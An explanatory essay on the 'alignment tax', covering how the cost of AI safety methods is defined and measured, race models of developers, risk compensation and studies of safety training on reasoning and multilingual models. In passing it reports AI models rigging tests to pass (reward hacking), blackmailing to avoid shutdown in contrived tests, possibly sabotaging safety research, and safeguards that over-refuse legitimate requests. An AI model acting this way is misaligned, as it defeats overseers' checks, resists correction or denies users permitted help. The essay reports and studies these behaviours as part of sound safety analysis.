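# Cheap safety methods for voluntary adoption versus expensive ones for a later mandate

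## What an alignment tax is, and two strategies for dealing with it

An AI system is aligned when it is trying to do what the people responsible for it want. This is hard to guarantee because developers train modern systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour as rules, and training can leave a system with habits or aims that nobody intended. For example, a coding model may learn to rig the tests that check its work instead of fixing the faulty code. Preventing this takes staff, computation and time, and sometimes makes the system worse at its job.

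The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of building a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. The definition on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers have long published, includes money, developers' time, extra computation and lost performance.

If the alignment tax is zero, the safe system is as good as the unsafe one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to skip safety. If the tax is total, making the system safe removes everything useful about it, and developers must either deploy something unsafe or go without. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano illustrated the second extreme by noting that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. What matters is how much they give up by doing so. Most people who write about the tax expect it to fall between these extremes, but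 that is a guess about future systems, and nobody has measured it.

### Where the idea came from

An early version of the idea covered only development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects to build a very advanced AI, with the same ideas and similar computers. One is in a hurry but careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. The other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore take at least three years if the careless one took two, and at least twelve if it took ten.

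The argument for this relied mostly on analogies with other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, at about a hundred times the usual cost per line, and Yudkowsky says most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These analogies make it plausible that strict safety demands slow a project down, but they can't establish the figure for AI. Yudkowsky proposed the 50% as a reasonable working assumption, on a page where readers could vote on whether they agreed.

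The phrase itself is slightly newer. Wiktionary's earliest citation for *alignment tax* is a talk that Christiano gave at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2019. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

Christiano's talk, whose slides appear in *AI alignment landscape*, also separated two ways of dealing with the tax, and most later discussion follows that division. The first is to reduce the tax. Researchers can take a kind of algorithm that is already easy to align, perhaps because people can follow how it reaches its decisions, and make it perform as well as its rivals, or they can find ways to align the algorithms that already perform best. The second is to get someone to bear the tax. The summary posted on the EA Forum lists two ways to do this: persuading individual developers to bear it,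 and arranging coordination that lets a whole group bear it together.

### Training from human feedback

The first real figures for the tax came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into a more helpful one called InstructGPT. Developers begin with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This teaches the model a great deal, but it doesn't train it to be helpful, so the model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

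The developers collect prompts like those users are likely to send, and people write good answers to them. The developers then train the model to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare several of the model's own answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a person would like a given answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, people evaluate the result, and usually some of the steps need repeating.

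The procedure depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano gives a painting as an example of where this fails. A judge may see that the painting is attractive but have no easy way to check whether the painter copied it, so the judge's feedback will reward copies along with originals.

### Three taxes and a common measure

Jan Leike, who was leading safety work at OpenAI at the time, broke the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

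The performance tax is lost capability. It can vary by capability, so a model might get worse at translation but not at programming. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and question answering. Alignment training can also raise scores, which makes the tax negative. These tests don't measure all of the tax. For example, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses, which made the product worse for customers who wanted it for those uses.

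The development tax is what the developer spends on researchers' time, computation and human feedback to make the system safe. Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that spending did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort. A fixed cost like this becomes a smaller share of the total as models grow more expensive. This is close to Christiano's test for a successful alignment method, which is that the share of resources spent on alignment should shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful.

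The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having a version safe enough to release. For GPT-3 the sequence of RLHF steps took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to get a fairly good model in three. Leike warned against extending that trend, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques, and a faster version of the old procedure will not help with those. (Yudkowsky's 50% covers more than this tax does, since it applies to the whole project and not only to the stretch after the model exists.)

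Alignment taxes come in different units, and a company can learn little about how safety will affect its business from a three-point drop on a translation test. Leike therefore proposed expressing lost performance as extra inference compute, which is the computation a model uses to answer rather than the computation used to train it. Suppose the original model reaches performance Z on some capability and the aligned version reaches only a lower level, Z′. If the aligned version needs T% more inference compute per task to get back to Z, the performance tax is T%.

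One simple way of spending more is to have the model produce several answers and keep the best, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. If the aligned model needs two answers every time to match the original's one, it uses twice the compute and the tax is 100%. More often, only some tasks will need the help. When a fraction *p* of tasks needs *n* answers and the rest need one, the average compute per task, relative to the original, is

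(1 − *p*) + *p* × *n*,

and the tax is whatever this exceeds 1 by, which is *p* × (*n* − 1). Take four answers on 10% of tasks. The easy tasks contribute 0.9 and the hard ones 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, for a total of 1.3 times the original compute and a tax of 30%. Leike's post gave 40%, and a reader corrected it. The slip was to count all four answers as extra, when the original model would have used one of them anyway.

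The measure is valuable because it puts a price on safety, but it works only where more compute can restore the lost performance. If developers trained a model to decline a type of request, it may well refuse a legitimate request of that type on the second or fourth attempt too, and that loss can't be expressed in compute. The measure also leaves out the cost of picking the best answer and the money and time the developer spent before release.

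### Two strategies

Christiano distinguishes two ways society might deal with the tax. Researchers deciding what to work on face a corresponding choice between two kinds of method.

A low-tax method has an alignment tax small enough that developers will adopt it by choice. Researchers who pursue this strategy try to bring the tax below each developer's acceptance threshold, the highest tax the developer will accept without being forced to. The strategy requires no legislation or agreement between rival companies, because each company adopts the method for its own reasons. Long Ouyang and colleagues made a similar argument in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which is quoted in Wiktionary. They wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

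Christiano set a very high standard for such methods. He wanted an aligned system to be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. It should need little additional data or computation and no special engineering for each field of use, and developers should remain free to use whatever techniques they like. He was this strict partly to guard against self-deception. Researchers can tell fairly easily whether a method could compete, but if it can't, it is very hard to estimate how far behind it will fall, and they can easily hope that the gap will be tolerable.

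The obvious danger is that the cheap methods will not be good enough. By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic than ever. *Alignment is not solved* gives his reasons. Anthropic's researchers had tested whether their models would harm people in contrived situations, for instance by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. They added some training examples and prompts to address this, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero. This is about the best evidence one could expect for the low-tax strategy, because a company in a fierce commercial race fixed a worrying fault with a simple remedy that nobody had ordered it to apply. But Leike also called the present situation "easy mode". People can still read and understand what the models do, which they rely on to write training examples, inspect transcripts and check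 progress. On tasks where people can no longer follow what models do, many of these remedies may stop working, and the developer may not notice.

A cheap method can also be adequate for safety but still too expensive for voluntary adoption. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. It doesn't help much if most companies accept the tax. In Christiano's analysis, if safety has a real cost, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever is willing to run the largest risk of catastrophe. A method therefore has to be cheap enough that even the least cautious developer able to build a dangerous system would adopt it.

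A high-tax method is one too expensive for developers to adopt unless someone forces them to or something badly frightens them. Researchers who pursue this second strategy develop and test methods that could make a system safe, even if no company would pay for them now, so that the methods are ready when the cost seems acceptable. That time might come with a mandate, which is a binding requirement from a law, a regulator or a treaty, or after a warning shot, which is an AI incident that does alarming harm but falls short of catastrophe. Either way, the strategy needs people outside the research community, above all governments, to act before the dangerous systems are in use.

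The second strategy is more specific than Christiano's "paying" because it supplies a safety method to spend money on. Campaigners can try to raise the amount that developers and governments will spend on safety without having any method in mind.

Some researchers think the cheap route will not suffice on its own. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, holds that safe AI is possible but that companies will not deliver it without regulation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports his view that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. That figure depends on an estimate of how dangerous AI is now. Experts disagree enormously about this, and a lower estimate would imply a much smaller improvement. The argument that competition discourages companies from adopting expensive safety methods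 does not depend on the figure. The plan summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a rough draft written for a safety-minded company with a lead of a year or less, considers a future in which the company finds a lasting solution to alignment and offers it to its rivals. If the solution is cheap, they use it. If it is expensive, rivals who are racing hard will refuse it, and a leader who keeps using it may fall behind. The remaining options are to outrun the rivals, sabotage them, or bind everyone through regulation or an agreement.

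Waiting for a mandate is risky because it may never come, may come too late, or may bind developers in one country while those in another carry on as before. Christiano thought enforcement would be difficult domestically and harder internationally, because a country that handicapped its own AI industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one. A higher tax also makes a safety rule harder to enforce, since each party gains more by breaking it. Work on reducing the tax is therefore useful even to someone who has given up on voluntary adoption, because a rule that imposes a 20% tax should be easier to agree on and enforce than one that imposes a 200% tax. Even if a government does mandate the expensive method, the method may be unfinished or may fail on the systems then in use.

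### What decides between them

The choice between the two strategies depends on three quantities. The required tax, *R*, is the lowest tax at which the available methods would make a system of a given capability safe enough. The acceptance threshold, *A*, is the highest tax that the least cautious developer able to build that system would accept voluntarily. *M* is the highest tax that a mandate could in practice impose on developers, and it should be larger than *A* if the mandate is worth having.

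If *R* is no greater than *A*, cheap methods are enough and developers will adopt them voluntarily. If *R* lies between *A* and *M*, safety is achievable, but the least cautious developer will not adopt the necessary methods voluntarily, so the outcome depends on whether expensive methods and a mandate are both ready in time. If *R* is greater than *M*, no available method is both sufficient and enforceable, and the remaining safe course is not to build the system.

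All of these numbers change over time. Research on cheap methods lowers *R*. Research on expensive methods can give *R* a value where no method would have worked before. If Leike is right about models that people cannot follow, *R* will jump as capabilities grow, perhaps with little notice. A frightening incident could raise both *A* and *M* within weeks.

*A* also depends on what the system is for. Leike pointed out that an AI doing alignment research inside a company isn't competing for customers, so the company can tolerate a tax that would ruin a commercial product. Suppose the research needed to make each new model safe would cost 1% of the model's development budget using an untaxed AI. A 1,000% tax on that AI would multiply the cost by eleven, to 11% of the budget, which a determined company could afford. The same tax on a chatbot would make every answer eleven times as expensive to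 produce.

For the next systems developers build, how does the required alignment tax compare with what the least cautious developer would accept voluntarily, and with what governments could make all developers accept?

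## When developers adopt a safety method without being made to

A developer that is free to choose will adopt a safety method when it is worth more to the developer than it costs. The cost is the alignment tax, and the method's total worth to the developer, in money, is the private benefit. Part of this benefit is that a safer model fails less often, so the company spends less on repairs and refunds. Customers may also trust the model more and pay more for it. The company runs a smaller risk of lawsuits, and its managers may fear a disaster enough to give up some profit to make one less likely.

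Suppose a company spends 50 a year on the compute to run a model, and a safety method would bring it a private benefit of 6 a year. If the method needs 10% more compute, it costs 5 and the company comes out ahead by 1. If the method doubles the compute bill, it costs 50 and the company refuses. The company would accept a compute tax of up to 12%, because 12% of 50 is 6.

Suppose the method is worth 80 to society, including everyone an accident might harm. At a cost of 50, society would gain 30 from its use, but the company would still refuse because nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. Research that cut the tax from 100% to 50% would not change the company's decision. The tax would have to fall to 12% for the company to adopt the method, unless a law required it.

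Real companies choose among many safety methods at once. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer with a limited safety budget, meaning the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. Safety researchers can find methods that provide more safety within the same budget, or they can try to increase the budget. The model fits a developer that shares the researchers' worries but is in a hurry because a competitor is close behind. Such a developer will pick the methods that remove the most risk for the usefulness it gives up.

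The description is a poor fit for a company that adopts safety methods to satisfy others. If the pressure comes from worried staff, the public or outside assessors, the company gains most from whatever reassures those people most cheaply, and that may do little about the risk. A low tax is then not enough to get a good method adopted. It also helps if outsiders can understand the method and check that the company is using it.

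### Competition and the acceptance threshold

Now suppose that a rival sells a similar model without the safety method, and that a tenth of the company's customers leave when it adopts the method because its service has become slower or more expensive. Revenue falls to 90. The compute bill, including the 10% tax, is 49.5 because the company has fewer customers to serve. That leaves a profit of 40.5, or 46.5 with the private benefit of 6, compared with 50 if the company had refused the method. If it would lose those customers however small the tax was, its acceptance threshold drops from 12% to about 2%.

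Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. Anthropic dropped that commitment, reasoning that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace".

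The change is smaller than it looks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections, and that a footnote in the old policy let it lower its standards if competitors did not keep up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments in that situation. Williams and Freund worry that other companies may use the update as an excuse. Eleven of them have adopted similar policies since Anthropic published its first.

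The new policy also lists cases in which Anthropic will accept a large burden for the sake of safety, all involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, unless it comes to believe it has lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a single rival finds a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it makes no firm promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the dangerous case.

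### The least willing developer

A developer with a high acceptance threshold makes only its own systems safer. How much the least willing developer matters depends on how a disaster could happen. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) consider both the case where every developer in the race might independently cause a disaster and the case where only the winner can.

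Suppose two developers each have a 99% chance of avoiding a disaster and a third, careless one has a 50% chance. If any of them can cause a disaster, the chance that all three avoid it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 49%, and most of the risk comes from the careless developer. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the careless developer has just a 10% chance of winning, the chance of avoiding one is about 94%.

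The first case seems closer to the truth for systems that are dangerous even if they aren't the best on the market, such as a second-rate model that can help design a weapon. A voluntary method for such systems has to be undemanding enough that even the least willing developer able to build them will adopt it. The second case applies better to dangers that only the most advanced system poses, where the leading developer's threshold for adopting a method matters most.

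### Safety spending in a race

Jensen and colleagues built a model to find out how the price of compute affects what developers spend on safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Call the compute it spends on performance *y* and the compute it spends on safety *x*. Then its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *y*ᵝ

*s* = *A* × *x*ᵅ ÷ *p*ᶿ

Here *s* is the odds against that developer causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance of safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how fast safety and performance grow with the compute spent on each. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable, so a high θ means the alignment tax rises steeply with capability. θ can be negative when only safe products perform well in the market.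 Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer takes a loss if there is one. The researchers then searched by computer for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own.

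Cheaper compute lets every developer buy more for both safety and performance. The effect on safety depends on θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Suppose α and β are both ½ and a developer quadruples its compute for safety and for performance. Its performance doubles, and the extra safety compute by itself would double the odds of safety. After accounting for the higher performance, odds of 9 to 1 (a 90% chance of safety) rise to about 12.7 to 1 (93%) if θ is ½, but fall to 4.5 to 1 (82%) if θ is 2.

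The general condition compares two elasticities. One per cent more safety compute raises the odds of safety by about α per cent, while one per cent more performance compute lowers them by about θβ per cent. When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes the race safer if and only if θβ is greater than α, or equivalently θ > α/β. Cheaper compute helps only when θ < α/β. (The paper's introduction words this the wrong way round, but the formal claim and the algebra agree.)

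Nobody knows which side of the line AI is on. The paper's one piece of favourable evidence is that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. That evidence dates from 2022 and concerns chatbots whose answers people could easily judge. If Leike is right that many current remedies may fail once people can't follow what models do, θ could be low today and much higher later. Cheap compute would then improve safety at first, but stop doing so at about the time safety mattered most.

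In the model, if a single developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can turn its resources to safety until the chance of a disaster is close to zero. But a modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that a small lead can be especially bad because the developers just behind may cut safety to catch up. This can happen even when the subsidy goes to the more careful developer. The summary suggests making discounts conditional, for example on passing a safety audit. In the earlier example, a discount worth 5 would raise the company's private benefit from 6 to 11 and its acceptance threshold from 12% to 22%.

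These results come from solving the model by computer at many chosen settings, so they are patterns that have not been proved to hold in general. The result about very large subsidies also depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wanted a more capable system for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had dropped out.

### When fear of disaster stops counting

In that model, a developer that fears disaster has a reason to spend on safety, because its spending changes the odds. David Tan first circulated a model in December 2025 in which the fear has no effect at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Each can deploy first or let the other do so. Deploying costs *I*. With probability π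 the system is aligned and the first to deploy wins a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival *D*, whoever caused it. In the simplest version the second developer wins nothing, and the expected payoffs are

deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

coming second: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, *D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

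For example, suppose the prize is 50, the cost is 10, the chance of alignment is 80% and the loss from a catastrophe is 500. Deploying first is worth 40 − 100 − 10 = −70 and coming second is worth −100, so a rational developer deploys even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −970 and −1,000, and the developer would still prefer to go first by the same margin of 30. Tan calls the range of prizes for which a developer deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". With the original numbers it runs from 12.5 to 137.5, and a worse catastrophe widens it.

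The argument depends on excluding the case where neither developer deploys, in which both get zero rather than −70 or −100. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will deploy if given the chance. He contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which lets the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. The disagreement is mostly about whether one developer's restraint can affect what the other does. Where it can, fear of disaster still gives developers some reason to hold back.

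Tan's basic model also gives both rivals the same chance of building a safe system. If a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one gives the developer more reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With *D* at 500, deploying first is worth an extra 50 to it, because it thinks a catastrophe is 10 percentage points less likely with its own system.

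So a developer's fear of disaster should count towards its private benefit only to the extent that its own choices change the chance of disaster. Legal liability is different because it falls on the developer that deploys and not on the one that waits, so it does affect the choice between the two. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2*D* would make a developer wait until deployment was worthwhile for both rivals together. He accepts that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, but smaller penalties would still make developers more patient. Sharing the prize would also work, though in the example the second developer would have to receive about 48% of it.

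### Risk compensation

Even if every developer adopts a cheap safety method, the world may not become much safer. People often respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In a 1975 study, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more recklessly. An AI developer could likewise use the money it saves on safety to build or release a more capable model.

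Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, shows how far this could go with only one developer and no competition. The developer chooses a level of capability *C*, given an amount of safety work *S* that other people have done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), where exp is the exponential function, so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth *C* + *k* to the developer. Here *k* is how much better it considers life without the AI than a catastrophe, which is worth zero. The developer therefore maximises

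exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

and the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative. Each extra unit of safety work leads the developer to add a unit of capability. If *k* is zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If *k* is positive, which is more plausible, more safety work makes a catastrophe *more* likely.

This strange result depends on the developer always valuing more capability. If extra capability becomes useless or impossible beyond some point, the developer eventually reaches that point, and all further safety work then reduces the risk. The table shows what happens when *k* is 1 and capability cannot go above 3.

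| Safety work | Capability the developer chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Aviation followed roughly this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Racing drivers, however, gain from going a little faster, and the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series.

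Competition between AI developers tends to strengthen the effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a breakthrough, known to every company, that makes many AI systems safe at little cost. Several years later, the systems on the market could be just as risky as before, because each company has used its new margin of safety to compete on performance. The safety gain lasts if the companies were already pushing performance as far as they practically could, because they then can't trade the added safety for more performance.

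A cheap method therefore does the most good when a reckless developer adopts it, because that developer was never holding back out of caution. Unfortunately, a reckless developer is also likely to accept only a small cost for safety. This is a further reason to make safety methods very cheap, not merely affordable for the companies that care most.

Researchers disagree about whether safety work could increase total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. Trammell takes the possibility more seriously for a developer that is holding back a great deal, but he expects that in most cases extra risk-taking would offset only part of the safety gain. Measured safety improvements usually do help, and people normally take a while to respond to them by taking more risk. In 2024 Trammell thought fear of accidents was not restraining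 AI developers much, so they had little caution to give up. He expected this to change once companies could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

Anthropic's policy shows how risk compensation might work. A company that holds a model back until it can make a strong safety case will release the model sooner if a cheaper method lets it make that case sooner. The public gets the model's benefits earlier, but the risk may stay close to the level the company considers acceptable. The risk could exceed that level if the company overestimates how well the method works.

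Researchers can choose to work on methods that make the next planned model safer but do little for much more capable ones. Such methods give the developer less reason to build the more capable models. A rule that required a safety method and also capped capability would similarly prevent the developer from using the safety gain to justify a model above the cap.

### Alignment windfalls

An alignment windfall is an investment in safety that is worth making for the profit alone, which the company usually expects within a year. In the first example, a method that cost 2 and brought a private benefit of 6 would be a windfall. Methods that make a model more capable are the obvious candidates, but a method could also make a model slightly slower and still be profitable by winning customers' trust or attracting good engineers who want to work for a responsible company.

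A company can miss a profitable safety method because it doesn't know the method exists. Start-ups tend to plan a month or two ahead and improve what already works, so they rarely explore ideas whose benefit is uncertain. A company that finds a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret from its rivals. Researchers can therefore change what companies do by finding such methods and publishing evidence that they are profitable, even if costs and laws stay the same.

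RLHF is the best-known safety method that developers adopted voluntarily. It added only modestly to development costs, and customers much preferred the resulting model. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, is a smaller example. Its system breaks a research task into small steps that people can check, instead of asking one large model for the whole answer. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so they will pay for work they can check. A company whose users mainly want quick, entertaining conversation has much less reason to use this method.

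Publicity can also change what customers want. Volvo spent decades advertising crumple zones, airbags and side-impact protection, and built a brand that made safety profitable. AI companies could compete in the same way if enough of their customers understood the risks and could tell which products were safer. Customers can currently judge some risks more easily than others. A researcher using Elicit can check whether it described a source correctly, but no customer can check whether a model would sabotage its developer's safety research given the chance.

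## How the cost of safety methods is measured and brought down

To measure a performance tax, researchers usually test a model, train it to be safe, and test it again on the same questions. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, writes the change as

Δ = *J*(after) − *J*(before)

where *J* is the model's score on reasoning tests. If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the tax. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax. Researchers compare the model with an earlier version of itself because two unrelated models would differ in many ways besides safety.

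### What safety training did to reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The developers of the paper's main model, s1.1-32B, had trained it to reason, which made it much better at maths and science but also far more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, and tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model first reasons at length about the request.

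The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on three tests, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer. AIME and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests science at doctoral level.

| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
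| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the average reasoning score fell by 31 points, below its level before the model was trained to reason. This is plausibly because training on a thousand one-line thoughts taught the model to think less about everything, though the researchers did not test this. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the questions.

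The two versions are not equally safe, so SafeChain isn't necessarily the better choice. A developer that needs harmful answers below 5% can't use the SafeChain version, so for that developer the 7 points don't measure *R*, the required tax. SafeChain did even worse on another model, LIMO-32B, where the GPQA score fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance. AIME has 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. The losses from DirectRefusal are much too large and consistent to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and they warn that safety training by reinforcement learning might give different results.

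### What the test scores miss

The DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight powerful chips, and SafeChain took about fifteen. DirectRefusal had the smaller development tax, but its performance tax was much larger. These times cover only the training run, and a company would also have to pay people to write the examples and check the results. The scores don't measure delay, since they would be the same whether the company needed a week or a year of testing before it trusted the new version enough to release it.

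The tests can also be too easy to show a loss of ability. A model that scores 99% before safety training and 98% afterwards may have lost a lot of ability on harder problems that the test doesn't contain. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis which found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at separating the best models. It also cites a review in which only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Without these, readers would struggle to tell a small loss from noise.

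The same survey warns that a safety score can improve while the property it represents remains uncertain. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. A company may well want its model to decline this, but learning to decline it doesn't stop a coding model from rigging the tests that check its work. The tax in the table is for teaching a model to refuse certain requests, and there is no reason to expect the tax for honesty or obedience to be the same.

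Ordinary tests miss another cost because a maths problem rarely sets off a model's safety training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore used requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. They took four large open models and made a second version of each by removing the direction in its internal activity that controls refusal. Both versions answered 1,800 requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another AI model then judged which answer was more helpful. The researchers define the safety cost in a language as

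Cost = the share of comparisons won by the version without safety training

The useful information is how this figure differs between languages. It isn't the percentage of usefulness lost, because two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons that weren't ties.

For most of the models, the safety methods reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Outright refusals explained only part of this. On two of the three sets of requests, the safe and unsafe versions refused almost equally often in most cases, but the safe version gave fewer practical steps and covered less of the subject. Protection was also weaker in many languages than in English.

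The model Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. Its version without safety training won 57% of comparisons in English but only about 48% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Safety training did little to reduce performance in those four languages because, as the safety scores show, it often failed to take effect outside English. A small loss in performance is a good result only if the training also makes the model safer.

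Removing a direction from a finished model might do other damage, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point. The versions differed only in whether 20,000 of their examples were English safety data or ordinary instructions. The loss from safety training was again largest in English, at 58% against 42% for the other languages. This supports the method, but it reproduces Qwen3's unusual pattern rather than the common one, so the finding that speakers of other languages usually lose more still depends on the models with a direction removed. The automatic judge seems reasonably trustworthy, because it agreed with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese on the winner in 88–93% of comparisons where neither called a tie.

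### The tax as an angle

All of these measurements come after the developer has paid for training. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition that a developer could in principle apply before training.

A language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have evidence that some concepts correspond to directions in this space. For example, moving the point in one direction makes the model more likely to refuse. Young assumes that there is a safety direction *v*, along which the model becomes safer, and a direction for each capability. Safety training moves the point, and a penalty built into the training limits the distance it can move to *B*.

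The tax rate τ is

τ = ‖*Pv*‖²

where *v* has length 1 and *Pv* is the part of it that lies within the space formed by the capability directions. If safety has nothing to do with any capability, *Pv* is zero and so is the tax rate. If safety lies entirely within that space, the rate is 1. With only one capability, τ is cos²α, where α is the angle between the two directions.

Without changing any capability, training can add at most *B*√(1 − τ) of safety, where *B* is the available safety and τ is the tax rate. This is 95% of the available safety at a tax rate of 10%, 71% at 50%, and 32% at 90%.

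A developer willing to change the capability by an amount *C* can get a safety gain of up to

*S* = *C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − *C*²)

Suppose *B* is 10 and the directions partly conflict, with an angle of 120° between them. If the developer accepts no loss of capability, it can gain 8.7 units of safety. If it accepts a loss of 1 unit, it can gain 9.1. Gaining the full 10 units of safety means losing 5 units of capability. The first 87% of the safety gain therefore requires no loss of capability, and each further increment requires a larger loss than the last.

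The tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but because it is a square, it doesn't show whether making a model safer raises or lowers its capability. A developer must know that too. Young writes that at a rate of 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By the paper's own formula, this is true only if safety and capability point in opposite directions. If they point in the same direction, the rate is also 1, but every step towards safety makes the model more capable.

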